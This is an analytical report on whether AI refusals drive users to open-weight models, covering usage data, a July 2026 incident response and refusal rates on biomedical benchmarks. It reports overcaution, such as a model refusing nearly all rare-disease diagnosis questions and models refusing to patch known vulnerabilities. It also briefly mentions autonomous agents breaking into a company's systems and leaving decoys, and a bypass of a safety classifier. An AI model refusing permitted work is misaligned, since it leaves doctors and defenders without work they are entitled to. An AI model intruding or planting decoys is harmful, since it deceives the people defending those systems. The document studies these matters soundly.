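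In Awan and colleagues' survey, 26 of the 170 people who described their biggest frustration (15%) complained of censorship, such as needless refusals and blocked creative writing. Only invented facts drew more complaints. The censorship complaints were mostly about ChatGPT and Claude. Grok was the only assistant whose users rated content policy as their most important reason for choosing it, and five of the six people who had switched to Grok as their main assistant came from ChatGPT. Those numbers are tiny and come from a sample of keen users, and the researchers describe their complaint counts as rough indicators. Still, Grok is a closed service, so people who chose it for its looser rules were using a model that a company could monitor. DeepSeek's users said their main reason was that other people had recommended it.

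### Role-play and adult content

Critics most often allege displacement in role-play, where the model plays a character or improvises a story with the user. The largest dataset on role-play comes from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, December 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, examined over 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that went through open-weight models, and programming for another 15% to 20%. Closed models' share of all role-play tokens fell from roughly 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late autumn, with open models processing the rest. The shift in open models' overall share of traffic was smaller and has other causes.

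Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-players because they are often less constrained by content filters. That is plausible, but they did not test it or see the text of the conversations. Price could produce much the same pattern. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which uses data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, found open models 90% cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence, and role-play belongs to the high-volume, low-cost part of OpenRouter's traffic. Developers have also tuned open models for dialogue and for keeping a character consistent. A hobbyist might choose an open model for its price and role-play ability without ever having had a request refused.

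The 52% figure is the share of open-model use that is role-play, not a displacement rate. It could be high even if most people who met a refusal elsewhere had rewritten the scene instead of switching models. The fall in the closed models' share is better evidence because it tracks the same activity over time. However, its start doesn't coincide with any particular tightening of rules, and newcomers who started on open models would lower the share just as people who switched would.

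Much role-play is also harmless. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of role-play tokens were labelled as role-playing games, about 16% as resources for writers and only 15% as adult. If that last proportion holds for open models alone, sexual role-play made up around 8% of their use on OpenRouter. The true share could be higher, because the automatic labelling used at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and a story can turn sexual later. The labels also came from a sample of about 0.25% of requests, drawn from customers who had agreed to share data for a discount. OpenRouter also cannot count use of models that people run at home, where this kind of writing is most private.

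An adult who moves to an open model to write erotica about invented adults causes very little harm by doing so, whereas sexual images of real people harm people outside the conversation. In the break-even formula, the move to write erotica brings back almost none of B and reduces L.

### Three restrictions on companion and story apps

The calculation changes when a rule exists to protect the user, as with children or people who have become dependent on a chatbot. In every age group, between 28% and 38% of Zou's respondents used an assistant for companionship. Three well-known apps have suddenly limited this use. Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of how many users left or where they went, so the evidence that users moved is anecdotal and mostly from forums.

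The clearest case of users moving to open-weight models followed a filter in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used OpenAI's GPT-3. In April 2021, after pressure from OpenAI, the game's maker, Latitude, began filtering stories for sexual content involving children. The filter also interrupted innocent stories, and players objected that staff could read private stories it had flagged. Many said on forums that they were cancelling their subscriptions. In June a rival called NovelAI opened, promising uncensored, encrypted stories and using models adapted from open-weight ones. Hobbyists ran similar models at home with a program called KoboldAI. These models were far smaller than GPT-3, so the players who switched gave up quality for freedom and privacy. The people the filter was aimed at could switch too, and no moderator would see what they wrote on an encrypted service, but the evidence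 is anecdotal and doesn't show how many did.

Replika, an app that offers a virtual friend or partner, stopped its characters from engaging in erotic role-play in February 2023. Days earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered its maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Users wrote on Reddit about losing a partner, and some said they had gone to competing apps. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The reversal suggests that Luka feared losing customers, although its users' distress might have been reason enough. The competing apps included other hosted services, so users could leave Replika and still be subject to a company's rules.

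Character.AI, where users chat with characters that other users have created, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, starting with a daily limit of two hours. The company was facing lawsuits from families who blamed its chatbots for harm to their children, including suicides. It said that minors made up less than a tenth of its users. A blocked teenager could claim to be older and stay, with the settings meant for adults, or could go to a general assistant, try another companion app or stop altogether. The value of r differs greatly between these routes. A general assistant with protections for teenagers might be safer for a lonely 15-year-old than the original app, while an app that never asks for an age could well be worse. Forum posts from teenagers looking for replacements show that some wanted to move, but not which kind of app they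 found or how many gave up.

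## Security and biology professionals blocked by safeguards

Security staff and biomedical researchers provide more precise evidence than companion app users, because some have published what they asked, which models refused and what they used instead. Their work also resembles the misuse that worries developers most. A hospital's security team handles live attack code, and a biologist may ask the same question about a virus as someone who wants to spread it.

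### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 a system of autonomous AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's responders had to work out what the intruder had done and in what order, which credentials it had touched, and which actions were decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried frontier models through commercial interfaces, but the providers' filters blocked their requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would usually have expected.

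Running the model in-house also kept the attacker data, and the credentials it referred to, within the company's systems. The responders had tried the hosted models first, so the refusals made them switch, though Pouladian, an investor who writes about AI, suspected that the real reason for choosing an open model might have been speed or keeping data in-house. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an incident, both to avoid refusals and to keep data in-house. A company that follows this advice will go straight to the open model next time, even if a hosted one would not have refused.

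The post adds, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and the company reported its experience to the providers. Others drew a stronger conclusion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that defenders in the middle of an incident can't have tools that flag their accounts or refuse to examine malicious code. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, presents the case as a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) notes that the intruding agents were OpenAI's, and that a ban on Chinese models would have left the responders with only the American ones that had failed them.

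These responders meant no harm, so their move to an unmonitored model brought back none of B, the harm that the filters prevent. The episode does show part of L, the burden on legitimate users. That burden was small here because the substitute worked, but Hugging Face was unusually well prepared. Its business is distributing open models, and it had the hardware to run GLM-5.2, which has about 753 billion parameters according to SiliconANGLE. A commenter on the post asked whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be enough for a company without such hardware. A firm that had to find that out during a break-in would lose much more time.

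### The Kimi K3 claim

David Sacks's example of Kimi K3 fixing bugs that American models had refused to fix came from a developer who posted on X as @callebtc two days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The developer had a complete vulnerability report for a piece of software, according to KOCPC's *U.S. developers say that Codex and Fable refused to fix security vulnerabilities* (2026), and said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex and Anthropic's Fable had both refused to fix the vulnerabilities. The developer said the repairs cost $250 with Kimi K3.

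If it is accurate, the developer probably moved to a hosted service rather than a self-run model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The developer's code and a list of its unpatched flaws would then have passed through a company's servers, which is what Hugging Face avoided.

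The same evaluation found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. That doesn't contradict the developer, since repairing bugs that have already been described is easier than finding or exploiting them. A weaker model may be a full substitute for repairing known bugs, though a poor one for the harder tasks. The refusals, if they happened, also look like mistakes by Anthropic's later standard, because in October its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed patching known issues among the tasks that anyone could do on its generally available models without special approval.

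### Identical text from defenders and attackers

Mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid because a filter uses only the text of each request. A classifier scores the request, and the developer blocks it if the score is above a threshold. If a responder pastes in an intruder's commands and asks what they did, and an attacker pastes in the same commands and asks why they failed, the two requests will get similar scores because nearly all their text is the same. Changing the threshold would either allow both or block both. To tell them apart, the developer needs information from outside the request, such as who sent it and which systems that person is responsible for.

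Developers choose the threshold knowing that it will block some legitimate work. In a notice Pouladian received in July, Anthropic described its safeguards as "intentionally broad right now" and said they allowed it to offer Mythos-level capabilities sooner. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders in August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

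### Refusals of biomedical questions

The best evidence in biology comes from a test of models rather than a case of a user switching. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5, two older Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight sets of biomedical questions. It scored responses against fixed answer keys and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused a substantial share of the questions in six of the eight sets.

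| Question set | Task | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnose a rare disease from a list of symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Answer questions about tissue images | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA | Answer a question from a research abstract | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | Medical licensing exam questions | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA (text) | Specialist exam questions | 2,450 | 12.4% |
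| MedXpertQA (images) | Specialist questions with clinical images | 400 | 8.0% |

On RareBench, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, and the other three models refused none. The refused questions had little to do with weapons. Many RareBench cases involved inherited metabolic disorders in children, and 92% of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused came from the first stage of the licensing exam, which covers basic science such as anatomy and pharmacology. The questions were not especially hard either. Of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, all three other models answered 215 correctly.

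Rewording the prompt helped little. The RareBench prompt had described the model as a clinical decision support system. When Okonkwo and colleagues tried a neutral version on the refused cases, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them. With that version, it refused nearly every case in the collection dominated by childhood metabolic disorders but only about half in another, where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. (The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they leave exactly 104 cases answered, which fits only the reworded one.) Even among three patients with Marfan syndrome in the same collection, Fable 5 answered for two and refused the third.

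Anthropic had said that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, would answer flagged requests. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this in their 1,945 refusals. However, they used the API, and Claude app users may have had a different experience. They also asked each question only once, and took their questions from exams and case collections rather than from working doctors. Their refusal rates are therefore not comparable with Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with medicine. Anthropic says it has since loosened these filters, beginning with Fable 5.1 in September.

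A doctor who met one of these refusals could have switched to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5, both good substitutes. Opus 4.8 named the correct disease first in 27.4% of RareBench cases and included it among its ten suggestions in 56.8%. GPT-5's figures were 27.7% and 49.4%. Fable 5 put the correct disease first in 39.4% of the 104 cases it answered after rewording, but those cases may have been easier. The doctor might therefore lose some accuracy by switching, but would still be using a closed model whose developer could filter and log requests, as would a malicious user who switched. Okonkwo and colleagues tested no open-weight models, so their results don't show whether one would have done as well as Opus 4.8.

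Fable's filters repeatedly interrupted Pouladian while he was writing a primer on biotechnology, and a daily usage limit unrelated to safety stopped him in the same week. He complained but kept paying and finished the primer. He calls the problem "not annoying enough to leave over." Readers have twice asked him for a pharmaceutical or climate team willing to say publicly that a refusal changed what it built, and he has not found one. He is a long-standing investor in Nvidia, which sells chips for both open and closed models, so he has no obvious reason to play down such cases.

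### How verified access works

Developers have responded to security professionals' complaints by verifying their identity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change in April as a move from restricting what models can do to checking who uses the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation, its security capabilities and the work they want to do. It weighs their identity, the risks, the intended use and how far they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion seems likely to favour a well-known security firm over a company that only wants to protect itself. Paying more does not guarantee access to the most permissive model.

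Anthropic's scheme began as a single level of access, and since October it has had three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gave these terms in early December:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer |
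| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews applications with the US government |

Defense Access and Red Team Access both use evidence about applicants that a filter does not have. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its registration details, and both must describe their security work and use certain protections on their accounts. Red Team Access requires more. A firm that tests other companies' defences can qualify with an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent work document or client reference.

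One security researcher blocked by Anthropic's filters received access within three hours of applying, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). The newsletter still described the original block as "the right call". It suggested that early approvals went to people with published research, credited discoveries or conference talks. Competent analysts without such a record may therefore wait longer, and the usual wait can't be estimated from one case.

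Figures on uptake are scarce. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In September, OpenAI offered cyber defenders $1 billion in AI credits, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (2026). The expansion figures describe the scheme's intended size, not how many people use it. Without the number of applicants or rejections, the share of blocked professionals who get access is unknown. Anthropic has given no comparable figure, though it attributes delays in Red Team reviews to high demand.

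### People the schemes leave out

The main weakness of verified access is that approval can take too long in an urgent incident. When Hugging Face's responders needed help, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* promised a decision within two business days, and the scheme didn't cover customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex. Hugging Face finished its analysis within hours, so even an on-time approval could have arrived too late. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused or say whether it had applied for verified access. A team can avoid the delay by applying before an incident, and Hugging Face also advises teams to prepare an open model in advance. But Anthropic warns that approved users may still find legitimate work blocked, and that it expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

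Freelancers and small firms face further obstacles. A freelance tester can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover break-in tests. Many small companies hire outside firms to handle their security. Anthropic's approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so to work on clients' systems an outside firm must apply separately for each service it sells. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications in about a week. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they have permission to test, but they may not give their customers access to the model.

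For foreign teams, access depends heavily on which country they are in and whom they work for. Besides checking identity, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, the chance that someone could divert the capabilities, and whether a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the French, German and Polish agencies and Ukraine's digital ministry among its users, and OpenAI models have helped Poland's national response team find six flaws in MikroTik router software. A private security firm in a country that the American developers exclude cannot get access this way, and an open-weight model is an obvious alternative.

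Verified access also doesn't give users the privacy of a self-run model. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse, unless they already have an exemption, and OpenAI doesn't exempt approved users from data retention by default. An incident responder who cannot send a client's stolen credentials to an outside company therefore gains little from approval. Biologists gain nothing from Anthropic's scheme, because it changes only the cybersecurity safeguards.

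### Open models help attackers too

One reply to the Hugging Face case is that GLM-5.2 can't tell a defender from an attacker either. It analysed the logs because nobody was filtering the requests, and it would have done the same for an intruder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the broader argument in July that wide access to capable models might well help attackers more than defenders. Pouladian, who opposes much of what Amodei wants, admits he can't refute this argument.

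The reply is sound against anyone who cites the Hugging Face episode as a reason to remove filters from hosted models, because the episode shows how much an unfiltered model helped one defender but not how much such models help attackers. The reply is a poor argument against the responders' decision to use GLM-5.2, because the model's weights were already public and using them gave attackers nothing new.

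The balance also depends on the task. An explanation of a finished attack helps the victim much more than the attacker, who already knows what happened, while a working exploit is valuable to both. Developers could therefore allow log analysis for everyone at less risk than exploit writing, though attackers would sometimes disguise one request as the other. In July, Anthropic blocked ransomware development even for approved users, but let them apply to do exploit work because it has defensive uses.

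Better filters and faster vetting would keep some professionals on monitored services, but others would still have reasons to run open models. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia cites privacy, lower costs on large volumes of data and freedom from rate limits, as well as content restrictions. She teaches a course on running models locally but advises against using only local ones. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that defenders can't safely depend on a few frontier providers, and recommend combining different models with conventional testing tools. A security team that follows this advice will use an open model for some of its work even if hosted models never refuse its requests, so the number of teams running open models would overstate how many switched because of refusals.

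## What shares of usage show about switching

Usage figures for the whole market don't show why people chose a model, and neither do counts of security teams that run open models. Most of the usage figures in the press come from OpenRouter, which is also the source of the role-play data.

### How OpenRouter works

A developer who builds an app directly on OpenAI's service writes code for that service and pays OpenAI. Moving to Anthropic means repeating much of that. With OpenRouter, the developer writes the code once, buys credit, with a 5.5% fee, and can switch among hundreds of models by changing the model name. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, and OpenRouter can send each request to the cheapest or fastest of them. Developers can also name a fallback model that takes over under conditions they set.

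OpenRouter also publishes each model's price, its daily tokens and the apps that use it most. AI developers mostly publish research on their own customers, so economists have few other sources for comparing rival companies. If restrictions push many people toward open models, the effect should appear early in OpenRouter's data, because its users can easily switch models.

### The shift in 2026

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of use on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Dawn linked the growing interest in open models to the US government's limits on Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese models gained the most. In the week to 22 November, they processed more tokens than American models for the 30th week in a row, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

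The June directive against Claude Fable 5 cannot have started that lead. Counting back 30 weeks from 22 November, the lead began in the week ending 3 May, about six weeks before the directive came on 12 June. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives the same start, counting 7–13 September as the 20th week. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Chinese models first overtook American ones in February, so American models probably regained the lead before the unbroken run began. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, an investor's analysis by Tunguz, put open-weight models at 69% of the tokens that went to named models by the start of June.

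The directive may still have sped up a trend that was already under way. Xiong Wei, an analyst at UBS Securities, told Yicai that large technology companies' interest in Chinese open models grew much faster from May to June, which overlaps with the directive, though he attributed the shift to value for money. The dates also don't rule out an effect from other restrictions, because models refused requests long before May and some of those refusals may have sent customers elsewhere.

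The weekly totals for each country leave out more than a third of the traffic. Yicai's November figures cover only the nine most-used models, and the October figures from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, appear to be limited in the same way.

| Week ending | All models (trillion tokens) | Chinese models | American models | In neither total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 35% |
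| 11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 | 39% |
| 22 November | 210 | 111.2 | 19.2 | 38% |

A country's total can jump when one of its models enters the top nine, because all of that model's tokens are then added at once. This is a likely reason the Chinese total rose by 51% in the October week while traffic on the whole platform rose by under 4%.

Use of American models also grew while their share fell. In the same week of November 2025, all the models on OpenRouter processed 7.18 trillion tokens. A year later, the three American models in the top nine processed more than two and a half times as many. Given the 2025 total, at most 7 trillion of the 111 trillion tokens that Chinese models processed could be work customers were already doing on OpenRouter a year earlier. The rest is new work or came from other services.

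Press reports often quote these shares without saying what they are shares of. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) gives 61% for February 2026, while Global Times, citing CNBC, gives 6% to 13%. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, also citing CNBC, reports more than 30% of traffic in every week from 8 February. But the CNBC passage quoted in HumanProgress' *Chinese AI Models Are Gaining Ground with US Companies* gives that figure as the share of American companies' tokens that went to Chinese models. Even the 55% and 33% are ambiguous, because OpenRouter says in one place that its market-share chart counts requests but labels it as a share of tokens on its *AI Model Rankings* page.

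### Prices, new releases and agents

Price is the most obvious alternative explanation. Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones, according to an OpenRouter employee quoted by The Decoder. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said the switch saved millions. Another chief executive, quoted in WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, compared the choice to one between a Ferrari and a Honda.

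Price isn't the only influence on these companies, however. DeepSeek raised its prices significantly in mid-August, yet use of its V4.1 Flash model grew by 60% in one week of October, according to Global Times. The model may have remained the cheapest good option, or customers may also have valued its quality.

New releases also move shares quickly. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about a trillion tokens within 24 hours of its release in September. Use of MiniMax M2.5, also from a Chinese company, nearly tripled in one week in February because of demand for coding. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 at around the time of the June directive, according to Dawn, so any jump toward open models that month has at least two possible causes.

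Closed models can also regain share from open ones, as they did in 2025. Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues report in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models rose from about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. They attribute the fall to popular closed models from xAI, chiefly Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in a widely used coding app. Open models thus lost share largely because a closed rival had good partners and a subsidised price.

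Free access makes usage shares harder to interpret, because someone who tries a free model may never have stopped using another. Some developers offer new models for free, and some test unreleased ones under false names, as OpenAI did when it put GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter as "Optimus Alpha". Two of the five most-used models in the October ranking were previews, although previews aren't always free.

Most of the growth in tokens probably has little to do with the number of users. Programming makes up nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens, and coding agents use tokens much faster than a person in a chat because they resend the relevant files and the earlier conversation to the model at each step of a task. Hosts store this repeated text and charge very little to read it back (a "cache read"). According to Yicai, cache reads made up about 90% of V4.1 Flash's volume, priced at around 0.6 cents per million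 tokens.

At that price, a trillion tokens cost about $6,000. A trillion fresh input tokens on GPT-5.5 would cost $5 million at the price in Fortune (2026). Other developers also discount repeated text, so the real gap is smaller. Still, a few companies running coding agents on a cheap model could move a ranking far more than thousands of chat users would.

Token shares can therefore be very different from shares of spending. Suppose a company spends $90 on a closed model that costs $5 per million tokens, and $10 on an open one that costs $0.50. It gets 18 million tokens from the closed model and 20 million from the open one, so the open model has 53% of the tokens but 10% of the spending. OpenRouter says of its rankings, "None of them measures users or spend." Yicai adds that American models remain highly competitive when customers pay for high-value tasks, and that Chinese developers have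 trouble turning their traffic into revenue.

### Chinese models, open models and the rest of the market

*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that the five most-used models on OpenRouter in mid-July were all Chinese and open-weight. But not every Chinese model is open, and companies elsewhere have also released open-weight models, including Mistral in France and Arcee and OpenAI in the United States. The share of usage going to Chinese models therefore does not measure how many people have moved to open weights. OpenRouter's figures also exclude models that people run themselves.

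OpenRouter also covers only a small part of the market. Its data exclude the developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and models on companies' own machines. Its customers are mainly app developers, many of them at startups. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, estimated that they were spending over $200,000 a day in April 2025, or about $73 million a year. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that companies' total spending on model APIs grew from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion over the first half of 2025. OpenRouter's share was therefore roughly 1% to 2%, though it may now be larger because OpenRouter has grown a great deal since.

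Larger companies may behave differently. Airbnb appears on lists of firms that have adopted Chinese AI, but it told CNBC that it mainly uses American models and makes limited use of Chinese ones, according to Cheng.

### Estimates of substitution between open and closed models

Market shares don't show where a departing customer goes. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, estimates how use shifts between products when prices change, using 27 weeks of prices and token counts from August 2025 to February 2026. It measures this with the cross-price elasticity, the percentage by which use of one product rises when another's price goes up by 1%. The elasticity averaged 0.126 between two open products or two closed ones, and 0.008 between an open product and a closed one. If a closed product became 10% more expensive,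 use of another closed product would rise by about 1.3% and use of an open one by less than 0.1%. The first elasticity is about 15 times the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 49.

Individual models' prices varied too little during those weeks to study, so Lisk combined 53 models into 20 products, each containing one company's flagship, mid-range or cheap models. A product's average price can then fall because customers moved to its cheaper models, even if no listed price changed. Lisk corrected for this with statistical instruments based on the number and quality of competing products. The correction works only if those factors affect a product's use solely through its price and its position within its group.

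Lisk's estimate comes from a nested logit. An ordinary logit assumes that customers who leave a product spread across the others in proportion to market share. If B has 30% of the market and C has 20%, customers leaving A split three to two between them, even if B is nearly identical to A and C is nothing like it. A nested logit first sorts the products into groups, here open and closed, and allows stronger substitution within each group. Leaving out the controls, Lisk's equation is:

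ln(s_j) − ln(s_0) = α ln(p_j) + σ ln(s_j|g)

Here s_j is product j's share of the market, s_0 is the share of everything outside OpenRouter, p_j is the price, and s_j|g is the product's share within its group. σ ranges from 0, where the groups make no difference, to 1, where everyone who switches stays in the same group. Lisk estimated it at 0.78.

The 0.008 is less direct evidence than it seems. In this type of model, the elasticity between groups is always −α times the market share of the product whose price changed. Lisk's α is −0.211, so 0.008 implies an average market share of about 4%. That share depends on the size of the whole market, which Lisk had to assume and set at twice OpenRouter's size. Assuming a somewhat smaller market hardly changes the ratio, but it jumps to 52 at two and a half times OpenRouter's size, and at three times σ exceeds 1 and the model is no longer valid. OpenRouter's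 tiny part of total spending in early 2025 suggests that the whole market was far more than twice its size. Lisk also chose the two groups in advance and did not test whether another grouping would divide customers more sharply.

Lisk's estimate makes switches like Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek look rare. But small weekly changes in average price are a poor guide to what a company does when one model costs a tenth as much as another. Lisk's data also end on 22 February, only two weeks after American companies began sending more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models.

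### Why a refusal is not a price rise

Even an accurate price elasticity would be little help in predicting how users respond to refusals. A price rise affects every request, and customers can stay by paying it. A refusal blocks one request, however much the customer would pay, and leaves the price and quality of the rest unchanged. The people who respond also differ, since price matters most to companies with large bills, while a refusal matters to whoever asked the question, perhaps only once.

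Customers who leave over price may also go to different places than customers who leave over refusals. After a price rise, a customer can buy something similar from another closed developer, but if all closed developers refuse the same request, no closed substitute is left. Lisk's result is more relevant to a single company restricting access, since it suggests that most of the customers who left would go to other closed services. But Kireyev and Vitorino found open models most competitive for risky prompts. Both findings could be right if customers move ordinary work because of price and risky requests because of refusals.

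### What happens when a new model arrives

Economists also use model releases to study substitution. They use the diversion ratio, the share of customers leaving one product who go to a particular alternative. It is similar to the displacement rate but covers anyone who leaves, not only people a restriction has blocked.

Demirer and colleagues compared the use of popular models in the 20 days before and after each major release. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rivals such as GPT-4o hardly changed. Claude 4 Sonnet likewise took use mostly from Claude 3.7. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew quickly without an obvious fall in the use of any competitor. Fradkin's earlier analysis, which their paper replaces, reached much the same conclusion. MIT FutureTech's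 *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where Fradkin presented the work, notes that older models often keep users even though switching is easy, perhaps because testing a new model is expensive or because customers have built their apps around the old one.

These results suggest that customers are more loyal than people assume when they say "they'll just use something else." But the method assumes that nothing else affected demand in the same weeks and that the new model did not bring new customers to OpenRouter. The results also may not show how customers respond to restrictions, because a release adds an option rather than removing one. Someone who ignores every new rival while Claude works well might still leave when Claude refuses a request.

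Demirer and colleagues also estimated a price elasticity of about −1.1, meaning that a host that charges 10% less than others for the same model gets about 11% more of that model's tokens. The estimate compares companies hosting the same open model, because closed models rarely vary in price between hosts. It therefore shows how price affects the choice of host, but not whether customers would leave a closed model for an open one.

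### Using several models at once

Customers who already use several models, which economists call multi-homing, can move a request from one model to another without dropping a provider. Fradkin found multi-homing in all four popular apps he examined, two for coding and two for chat and role-play. SillyTavern, a role-play app, used DeepSeek and Claude most. But an app's total usage combines many people's choices, so a mix of models doesn't show that any one person uses more than one.

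In firm-level data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent over 90% of their use to a single model, though a substantial minority sent at least 15% to a second. Demirer and colleagues see this as experimentation more than a settled division of work. Oren Michels, head of the software company Barndoor AI, told Dawn that nobody buys from only one AI company now. The Azure pattern fits poorly with that view, but the data are a year older than his remark and mostly cover OpenAI's models.

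A firm that mostly uses one model may still send the requests that model refuses to another. Filters affect only a small share of sessions, so the firm could redirect every refused request and still have more than 90% of its usage on one model.

### Data that would separate restriction from price

OpenRouter could produce a much better measure from its own records by finding requests that a closed model refused and checking whether the same customer sent nearly the same text to another model within the next hour. Price would matter little, because the customer was already willing to pay for the closed model. The share of refused requests that reappeared on an open model would directly estimate d for hosted alternatives, and OpenRouter could calculate it separately for medical, cybersecurity and fiction requests. The study would need customers' consent and a reliable way to recognise refusals,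 and it would miss anyone who switched to a model outside OpenRouter.

Changes in filters offer another test. Anthropic loosened its medical and biological filters with Fable 5.1, but a new release also changes quality and sometimes price. Researchers could compare topics within the same model, since the price per token is the same for every topic. If refusals had been driving medical users away, Claude's share of medical requests should have risen more than its share of marketing requests after the change. OpenRouter already labels a sample of requests by topic, including health and science, though the sample may be too small to show a modest change.

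Demirer and colleagues say the ideal experiment would give some randomly chosen users access to a model and withhold it from others. A developer could run a similar test on harmless but borderline requests by applying a stricter filter to half of a group of willing customers and tracking what the whole group uses over the next month. The customers would have to share their use of other services, including any model they run at home, because neither the developer nor OpenRouter can see it.

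## What users did when access was cut off

Several times since 2023, a government or company has cut people off from an AI service they were already using. Price explains little of what they did next, because they lost access suddenly and no cheaper offer came at the same time. Most had no harmful aim, so the evidence is mainly about ordinary customers.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, it received a Commerce Department order that immediately banned access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both affected models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable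 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible, which gave customers a reason to wait.

Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved them on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. By Anthropic's figures, in over 99% of cases the classifier blocks the bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Until 7 July, subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they had to buy usage credits.

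Because Anthropic had switched the model off for Americans too, nobody could get it back with a false location or a borrowed American account. Users could pick another Claude model, switch to another company's model, run an open model, or wait.

### What developers used instead

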